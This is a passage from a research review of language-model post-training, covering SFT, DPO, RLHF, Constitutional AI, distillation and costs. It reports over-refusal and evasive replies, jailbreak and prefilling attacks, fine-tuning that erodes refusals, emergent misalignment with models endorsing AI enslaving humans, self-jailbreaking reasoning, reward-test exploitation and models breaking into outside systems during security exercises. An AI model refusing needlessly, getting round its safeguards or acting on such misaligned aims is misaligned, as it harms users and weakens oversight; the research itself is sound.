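Plain SFT did badly on both counts in two of the three models. A bare refusal doesn't show the model which feature of the prompt called for refusing, so the model can learn to refuse whenever it sees the word "kill". Written reasoning links the refusal to the harm. The reasoning helped much less on WildJailbreak, where attack success stayed between 36 and 46 per cent.

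The same study tested ORPO, which adds a term to the SFT loss that favours a preferred answer over a rejected one. For Gemma, this cut attack success on StrongREJECT to zero, but the model still refused 31.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions.

Preference pairs can also reduce needless refusals. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model was trained to refuse in Hausa with SFT, then with DPO on pairs that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. After DPO, it still refused every harmful test prompt, and its false refusals fell to 11 per cent, close to the base model's rate. But its Hausa got worse. Between 94 and 95 per cent of its refusals were of low quality, whereas after SFT alone, 32 or 45 per cent were of medium or high quality, depending on the data. Pairs like these can reward a refusal even when it is badly written, because the alternative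 is a harmful answer.

### From human preferences to written principles

Anthropic used human judgements to train its first assistants to be harmless. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked which of two replies was more harmful. A reward model was trained on about 42,000 of these comparisons and about 44,000 on helpfulness. Reinforcement learning with this reward model made the assistant more harmless but also evasive, because an empty reply to a dangerous question is unlikely to be marked as the more harmful one.

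Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published later that year, was meant to reduce both the evasiveness and the human labelling of harm. It has two phases:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt. It then criticises its answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrites it. After up to four rounds of this, SFT trains a model on the rewritten answers.
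2. The new model writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, together with human comparisons on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF.

The first phase used about 183,000 harmful prompts, most of them written by a model. Crowd workers judged the resulting model more harmless than Anthropic's earlier RLHF models at a similar level of helpfulness, and it usually explained its objections instead of evading the question. Anthropic had told the workers to prefer such explanations to evasion, which favoured the new method. Anthropic gave no over-refusal rate but reported that too much training made the model preachy and prone to stock phrases of comfort.

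OpenAI's *Rule-Based Rewards* (2024) breaks the rules down further. The policy specifies the kind of reply for each type of request, such as a brief refusal, a sympathetic one for someone in distress, or a normal answer. A language model estimates whether a completion has features such as an apology or a judgemental tone. A small linear model turns these estimates into a score, and PPO trains on the sum of this score and a helpfulness reward model's score. OpenAI needed only about 500 human-labelled completions to tune the language model's grading prompts.

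Human raters found 97 per cent of the rule-based model's replies to harmful prompts safe, and the model answered 97 per cent of harmless prompts. A model trained on human safety labels gave only safe replies but needlessly refused 15 per cent of harmless requests. Which model is better depends on how much harm one unsafe answer can do. The rule-based model scored higher on OpenAI's summary measure, the harmonic mean of the two rates, by 97.1 to 91.7, but that measure weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally.

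The same approach works for honesty. If a user insists that the train takes 2 h 85 min, a rule can require the reply to correct the error without scolding. Rules are harder to write for questions where the grader doesn't know the answer either.

### Reasoning about the rules

The methods so far train a model to imitate answers that follow the rules, or reward it for producing them, without requiring it to learn the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), developed for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the safety policy. A reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant part of the policy, then writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, selects the good examples. SFT then trains on the prompt, reasoning and answer, with the policy removed from the prompt so that the model being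 trained has to recall it. Finally, reinforcement learning uses the second model's judgement as the reward.

OpenAI reports that the method reduced over-refusal and made its models more resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around refusals. Training with only the SFT stage or only the reinforcement learning stage gave intermediate results. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative, because o1 differs from it in much more than safety training.

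During reinforcement learning, OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge, in line with its general aim of not training on reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models distinguished safe from unsafe more reliably in their final answers than in their reasoning, and instead proposed rewarding both. That could make the two more consistent, but could also make unsafe intentions harder to find.

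Some researchers think reinforcement learning is unnecessary for safety training. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the structure of a model's reasoning with SFT on 1,000 examples and reported strong safety across several models and languages. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) uses both SFT and reinforcement learning. It first trains a model with SFT to check its own answers against safety rules, then runs GRPO with safety rewards.

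Laboratories have also combined methods in their products. For R1, DeepSeek used a separate safety reward model. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI stopped training the model to either answer or refuse and adopted *safe completions*, which reward the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was first given supervised training that included alignment data, then a longer stage of alignment training.

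### A few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines where in an answer safety training has its effect. It measures the KL divergence between a chat model and its base model at each token of harmful answers to 330 prompts. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence is large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

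The chat models had learned to begin refusals with a few standard phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening makes even a base model fairly safe. Starting the Llama 2 base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent, because the model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues.

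The weakness follows from how a model builds up an answer. The probability of a harmful answer is

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_{\le k}\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{\le k})$$

where *h*_{≤k} is its first *k* tokens and *h*_{>k} is the rest. Suppose safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model then gives the harmful answer less than once in a thousand attempts. But if something else supplies the opening, the probability is 0.9. Some software lets users write the start of the model's reply. With five tokens of a harmful answer in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time, and with 40 tokens 57.0 per cent.

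Neither SFT nor RLHF does much to prevent this. People who write demonstrations for SFT put the refusal first and don't write answers that start harmfully and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a policy that already refuses almost never samples a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful prompt, a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came first in half the training cases and after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the rest. They also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers, which kept its other behaviour stable. After this training, when the model was given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell to 4.5 per cent. An attack that searches for a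 string of characters to append to the prompt still worked 19.0 per cent of the time on one benchmark, down from 65.6. The model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent, though Qi and colleagues don't report whether it refused more harmless requests.

Later work has confirmed that safety training can reach deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran DPO in stages, which suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100. The models also resisted better when the opening of an answer was supplied for them.

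*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a chat model still has a usable signal of harm far into a harmful answer. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model's internal state at that point clearly distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and the distinction grew clearer further into the answer. Shallow safety training may therefore leave the model able to recognise harm throughout an answer but trained to respond with a refusal only at the start.

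### Harmless data can weaken refusals

If a refusal depends on a few tokens, a little further training may remove it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, without trying to make the models unsafe. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that the damage can level off after as few as 100 examples.

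The arithmetic of SFT offers an explanation. Every example in such a dataset begins by doing what the user asked, so training raises the probability of helpful openings, and this spills over to harmful prompts. The 2024 paper on token depth tested a remedy based on this idea. In its loss, the gradient for each token has the weight

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

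where π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as a token becomes more likely than it was. If a token's probability has risen tenfold, the weight is 0.02 with β_t at 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.89 with β_t at 0.1, the setting from the sixth token on. The opening therefore stays almost fixed while the rest of the answer can change.

The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 1.5 per cent for Llama 2 and 1.8 per cent for Gemma.

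| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary SFT (%) | Llama 2, constrained SFT (%) | Gemma, ordinary SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The constraint barely reduced performance on the first two tasks, but Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 37.4 per cent with it and 41.7 per cent without it. The constraint also prevented most of the effect of deliberately harmful training data, but this protection requires the company offering the fine-tuning to control the loss, because anyone with the model's weights can leave the constraint out. The Gemma column shows that the same harmless data barely affected that model, so results from one model may not apply to others.

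Preference training on ordinary data has a similar effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) ran DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena after SFT, and refusals of harmful prompts fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points. When the last part of pretraining had included safety data, they fell by 6.8 points. People voting on chatbots mostly reward helpful answers, and few of their votes concern requests a model should refuse.

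### Insecure code and broad misalignment

A model that loses its refusals complies with bad requests. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. When asked about other matters, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice. On eight questions chosen to bring out such answers, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Because of how the questions were chosen, the figure is not a rate for everyday use.

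The control experiments are the strongest part of the work. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a security class. The skill of writing insecure code therefore can't explain the result, but the assistant's implied intention probably can. A third model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, accepted more of them but showed much less of the broader misalignment. The effect varied across models and was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

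*Re-Emergent Misalignment* explains the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. That can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect in models without safety training too. It also found the effect after reinforcement learning with a bad reward, so SFT isn't the only cause, and a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that different narrow fine-tunes converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. On this view, "behave badly" is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than "write insecure code when asked for code". That would also explain why stating a harmless purpose in the prompt prevents the effect, since the examples then no longer show an assistant behaving badly.

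### Safety after SFT and after reinforcement learning

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) give the cleanest comparison of the methods in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained the same chat models on the same tasks, using either GRPO with a verifiable reward or SFT on correct answers from a larger Llama model. They measured the average performance loss on tasks outside the training, including two safety datasets. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle. All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

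| Model and task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

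The averages don't show safety separately. But they cover only five tests, so if one fell by ten points, the average change would stay near zero only if the others gained about ten points in total.

GRPO caused little forgetting because it trained on fresh completions. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most runs, and a simpler algorithm without group advantages caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SFT still caused a lot of forgetting even when the model had written the correct answers itself before training, but generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data prevented most of it. Distance from the starting model, which *RL's Razor* used to predict forgetting, didn't always predict it in these experiments.

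In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) measured the share of harmful answers that models gave to five sets of harmful prompts. Averaged over the models and prompt sets, this share fell by about 3 percentage points after RLVR and rose by almost 25 after SFT. The table gives the rates for the models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on three of the five sets.

| Model | BeaverTails (%) | Physical safety (%) | Q-Harm (%) |
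|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 16 | 10 |
| After RLVR on mathematics | 15.7 | 14 | 12 |
| After SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5 | 35 | 33 |
| After SFT (s1.1) | 50.3 | 29 | 45 |

The gap is large, but the comparison is not like for like. Other groups had trained the two SFT models on long reasoning traces, while the RLVR model learned from its own attempts at mathematics problems. The claim that RLVR leaves safety intact also depends on how the results are averaged. On BeaverTails, the largest set by far, with 1,000 prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose by nearly 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point on each rate. The overall average includes a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to 63 per cent of those prompts before RLVR and had few refusals that training could remove.

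Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They treat each completion as following a path *r*, with probability *g*(*r*) of a correct answer and *s*(*r*) of a safe one. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the change in safety on a given prompt is at most

$$\frac{\big|\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]},\qquad w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

If correctness is unrelated to safety, the covariance is 0 and safety doesn't change. No reply to a request for burglary tips earns a mathematics reward, so *w* is the same for every reply and the best policy answers that prompt as before. But this argument treats each prompt separately. In a real network, learning to solve the train question can also change the reply to the burglary request.

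*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found much worse results when it tested open reasoning models from several developers on StrongREJECT. The models they were built from gave harmful answers less than 5 per cent of the time, but after training only on mathematics, code and similar problems, the reasoning models did so between 60 and 95 per cent of the time. Some of the reasoning models justified answering by assuming, for instance, that a person asking how to steal credit card data must be a security tester. They could still correctly classify at least 95 per cent of the prompts as unsafe.

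Their list includes models trained only with reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict Cho and colleagues. But one of these, Nvidia's Nemotron model from *ProRL*, started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the earlier SFT may have weakened its safety. The studies also used different prompts, graders and thresholds for harm. Neither study establishes what RLVR alone does to a well-trained chat model over a long run.

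The evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce safety is clearer for agents. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) trained chat models to use a search engine. The trained models kept most of their refusals on ordinary harmful requests, but under attack they made more harmful searches than the original models. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO. Rewarding models for finding answers encourages them to search, and their original refusal training had probably included few decisions about what to search for. Researchers have also deliberately used reinforcement learning to remove refusals, so using it does not in itself keep a model safe.

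On present evidence, reinforcement learning on completions the model generates during training usually disturbs safety less than SFT on another model's answers, but developers can't count on it to preserve safety. Repairs often need little extra data. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the SFT data of one 7-billion-parameter model, and it refused over 95 per cent of harmful prompts while keeping its reasoning performance. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs the model being trained to refuse harmful prompts and uses the resulting reasoning as safety examples. This avoids training on another model's style, which is one likely cause of forgetting.

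### Fixes found by automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to search for and test a much wider range of repairs. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, in small open models. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and could not use a stronger model's answers. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so a rise from 60 to 80 per cent counts as 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

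The methods they settled on differed by problem:

- For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used SFT on non-sycophantic answers that the model had written itself.
- For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, mostly DPO.
- For jailbreaks, they combined safety fine-tuning with direct edits to the model's internal representation of refusal.
- For concealed uncertainty, they switched from SFT to preference optimisation when it worked better.

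Across all failures, 74 per cent of the methods used the model's own outputs, and larger training sets didn't improve the scores. For every failure, the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, they closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for ideas from human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. An earlier Anthropic project, Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (2026), also used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy and political bias.

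In a test closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored 65 per cent on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The researchers rejected any data that increased over-refusal. Small datasets can evidently be effective when developers know which failure they want to fix and can measure it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks without such measurements, automated research could look convincing but contain unnoticed errors.

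The study didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers need to repeat their safety tests after every training stage because later training can easily weaken refusals, and those tests must cover the right behaviour. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security exercises in 2026, and the company reported that its pre-release audits had found no sign of misalignment that severe. It has since added a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. It also found that biased reasoning had decreased over successive models, and suspects this is due to newer reinforcement learning and alignment environments.

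## How are the methods combined today, and at what cost?

Few developers use only one method. InstructGPT was trained with SFT and then RLHF, and R1 alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. It is usually hard for outsiders to tell what each stage contributes, because most companies publish only the finished model. But Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for the Allen Institute for AI's models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

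### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through three stages. The data sizes are for the 32-billion-parameter model.

1. SFT used about 2.25 million examples. Other companies' reasoning models, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the completions.
2. DPO used 200,000 pairs. The chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B, so nobody had to compare them.
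3. Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a language model graded general chat.

The table shows the results in per cent. After the first release, the researchers extended the reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps and called the resulting model Olmo 3.1.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
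| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA, factual questions | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval, chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

SFT probably brought the largest gain. The base model scored 43.8 per cent on MATH and the SFT model 95.6, although the test conditions differed. DPO then helped most with programming and chat. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the IFBench score, which is not surprising, since more than a quarter of its training prompts contained checkable instructions. It also cancelled DPO's gains on chat and factual questions. The jump in safety during the longer run is harder to explain, because none of the prompt sets was specifically about safety.

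How much a stage adds depends on what came before it. Olmo 3.1 Instruct answers without long reasoning, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored 8.2 per cent on AIME 2025 after SFT. DPO raised the score to 23.3 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9 per cent. In the reasoning model, SFT had already provided much of this mathematical ability, so the later stages added less.

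The order of the stages also varies. Apertus 1.5, an open model examined in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO.

### When imitation stops helping

After SFT, a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 per cent on ten benchmarks. DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised the average to 72.9. When the model was instead given more SFT on the chosen answers alone, its average fell to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B, which generated those answers, scores 83.2 on the same tests.

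Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen answers were worse than those the model had already learned from. In DPO, the model learns from the difference between the two answers. Features they share, such as the layout, largely cancel out, leaving whatever makes the stronger model's reasoning better. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when both had up to 32 attempts, so it had gained more than consistency. This doesn't contradict what Yue and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, because the answers used in DPO came from other models.

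The two later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, also worked better together than separately. In a comparison at 7 billion parameters, the SFT model averaged 70.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. These are single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used GRPO with most of the fixes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO and no KL penalty. The software that generates completions and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so they corrected for this by multiplying the token's loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap.

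When the researchers trained the model only on precise instructions, it got better at following them but worse at chat. Training on a mix of subjects in one run improved instruction-following just as much and kept the chat score from falling. But a single run forces all subjects to share one schedule and one set of settings, even if a mathematics answer takes minutes to write and a software task takes hours.

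### Specialists and one student

In 2026, several developers started to train the subjects separately. Lambert traces the pattern to MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages:

1. General SFT gives the model a common foundation.
2. Further SFT or reinforcement learning turns copies of it into specialists in different domains.
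3. One *student* model learns from all the specialists, which now act as teachers. Xiaomi calls this *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*.

The last stage is a form of training, though people often describe it as merging. Ettinger and colleagues used a different technique to combine two SFT checkpoints: they averaged the models' parameters.

DeepSeek uses essentially the same method. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trains a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each expert goes through SFT and then GRPO with rewards suited to its domain, and a single student model learns from all the experts. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes three specialists: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. The company then combined their abilities in one model.

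Training separate specialists lets teams work in parallel, and a failed coding run doesn't damage the mathematics model. However, this approach requires an extra training run for every domain, plus distillation at the end.

### How a teacher scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a completion, and a teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token itself. The student then moves towards the teacher's probabilities. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO, in which the advantage of a token becomes

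$$\hat{A}_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*_t is the token the student wrote and *y*_{<t} is the text before it. The advantage is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student did, and negative if it finds it less likely. Suppose the student answers the train question with "2 h 85 min".

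| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| h | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 85 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| min | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| End of turn | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |

Nearly all of the penalty goes to "85", where the answer went wrong. The end-of-turn token also gets a small penalty, because this teacher would sometimes have continued and corrected the mistake. With GRPO, if two of the eight answers in the group were right, all five tokens would get the same advantage of −0.58.

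The teacher's feedback is called dense because it includes a number for each token, which can mean thousands of numbers for a reasoning trace. A right-or-wrong check provides at most one bit of information per completion, and only about 0.08 bits if the student succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The teacher also provides feedback when every attempt fails, a case in which GRPO would have nothing to learn from. One completion per prompt is enough because there is no group average to compute.

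SFT on the teacher's answers and on-policy distillation both give the student a training signal at every token, but on-policy distillation teaches the student what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes. Training the student on its own completions should also reduce forgetting, as it did in the comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning.

The formula is closely related to the KL penalty in RLHF. The advantage, averaged over the student's outputs, is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Distillation replaces RLHF's reference model with a better model, the teacher, and makes closeness to it the main goal.

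Developers differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. The formula uses only the token the student wrote, so a student that writes "45" gets no direct correction for the 30 per cent chance it gave to "85". According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4, which has more than ten teachers, avoids this by comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary. That requires far more data for each token, as a vocabulary can be very large (Microsoft AI's has 200,019 tokens). *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model for engineering tasks that has four teachers. As a compromise, its training method keeps the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and adds the rest together. It also averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, which penalises the student more for giving a low probability to something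 the teacher would write.

### What the student inherits

Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, every advantage is zero, so this signal alone can't make the student better than its teachers. MiMo-V2-Flash therefore also learned from a verifiable reward for the result. Suppose the student solves a problem using a step to which the teacher assigns a low probability, and the step gets an advantage of −1.0. If the correct answer adds 1.73, the total is +0.73, and the step becomes more likely. For the later MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi also used a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers, to limit drift on prompts where the specialists would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs.

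Developers also have to decide which teacher scores each completion. In *Micius-Flash*, each completion goes only to the teacher for its category. This works well for the train question, but a request to write malicious software is both a coding task and a safety problem. If the completion goes to a coding teacher that now refuses fewer harmful requests, the student will learn to comply. A teacher that learned to exploit faulty tests could also pass on that habit, even if the student never trains on those tests. Developers therefore need to check the teachers for such faults before distillation and the student afterwards.

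These reports contain little evidence on how well the approach works compared with one mixed run. Xiaomi says its student fully mastered the teachers' expertise, and that MiMo-V2-Flash rivals DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 with half and a third of their parameters, respectively. But the three models differ in architecture and data as well as post-training. A fairer test would compare one mixed run with specialists and distillation, using the same starting model and total compute for each.

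### What each method costs

Olmo 3 gives unusually detailed cost figures. The main project took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 graphics processors (GPUs), including nine days of post-training. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the whole project comes to 2.75 million dollars. The table lists the methods' requirements and GPU-hours, which are calculated from the run lengths for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. For PPO, it lists InstructGPT's compute instead.

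| Method | Labels or tests needed | Networks in memory | Completions per prompt | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A good completion for each prompt | 1 | 1, stored | About 9,200 GPU-hours per run |
| DPO | A better and a worse completion | 2 | 2, stored | At most 1,200 GPU-hours per run |
| RLHF with PPO | Human comparisons for the reward model | 4 | 1 is enough | About 12 times the compute of SFT |
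| GRPO with verifiable rewards | An answer or tests for each prompt | 1, or 2 with a KL penalty | A group, often 8 to 64 | About 27,000 GPU-hours for 750 steps, 140,000 for 2,300 |
| On-policy distillation | A trained teacher for each domain | 2 or more | 1 is enough | Writing time, plus a teacher's pass over each completion |

The figures for SFT and DPO leave out the cost of producing the data, which is considerable because another company had to train the models that wrote it. Microsoft AI gave up this saving by training MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling from other companies' models. It argues that imitated abilities are quicker to acquire but less steerable and less robust. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, it did distill from its own specialist models.

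In reinforcement learning, most of the compute goes to generating completions. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo used 20 machines for generation and eight for training, and the training machines still spent 75 per cent of their time waiting. Completions averaged about 14,600 tokens, with a limit of 32,000. If every batch had waited for its longest completion, up to 54 per cent of the generation capacity would have been idle.

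Ettinger and colleagues avoided this by starting a new completion as soon as another finished. They also updated the policy while completions were in progress, which more than doubled the generation speed in a test. As a result, an older policy may have generated the start of a completion and a newer one the end, so large-scale training is only approximately on-policy.

### How long one attempt takes

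Agents make the waiting much worse. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million *rollouts* (complete attempts at a task) from one day of a production run. A turn is one step in the model's exchange with its tools or environment.

| Task | Median time (minutes) | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, questions about images | 2 | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 | 13 |
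| Competitive programming | 34 | 1 |
| Web research | 51 | 89 |
| Web development | 58 | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 | 249 |

A run of 1,000 training steps would take 65 days if each step had to wait for one 93-minute attempt, and about a day and a half if each attempt took 2 minutes. Groups add to the delay because all eight attempts must finish, and the chance that they all do so within the median time is only 0.4 per cent. These delays are why developers accept slightly outdated completions, and they are another reason to train the subjects separately. Distillation has an advantage in principle, because a teacher can score the first part of an attempt before the outcome is known.

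### Compute shares and missing figures

Judging by the same run lengths, post-training took about 6 per cent of the GPU time for the original Olmo 3 Think and about 15 per cent after the longer run, not counting evaluation. Both figures are far below the 55 per cent that SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. That estimate comes from outside both companies, and Lambert took the chart from a news site, OfficeChai.

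Other outside evidence supports this. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. It adds that Anthropic, xAI and Google also gained a lot from larger pretraining runs in that period. These shares shouldn't be read as the cost of training one model, though. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users.

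Safety measures also require compute. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began monitoring its models' reasoning more closely. Lambert cites OpenAI's estimate that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as running the monitored models.

The companies publish little that could confirm or correct such estimates. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-5.6's parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods. It said only that it used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to successful output, and named broad categories of data, such as public web pages and material from users. Microsoft AI published a long technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 but not a full list of its datasets or data providers. Lambert says the latest GPT models also use multi-teacher distillation, but without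 a published recipe, outsiders can't check this or find out what data the teacher models were trained on.
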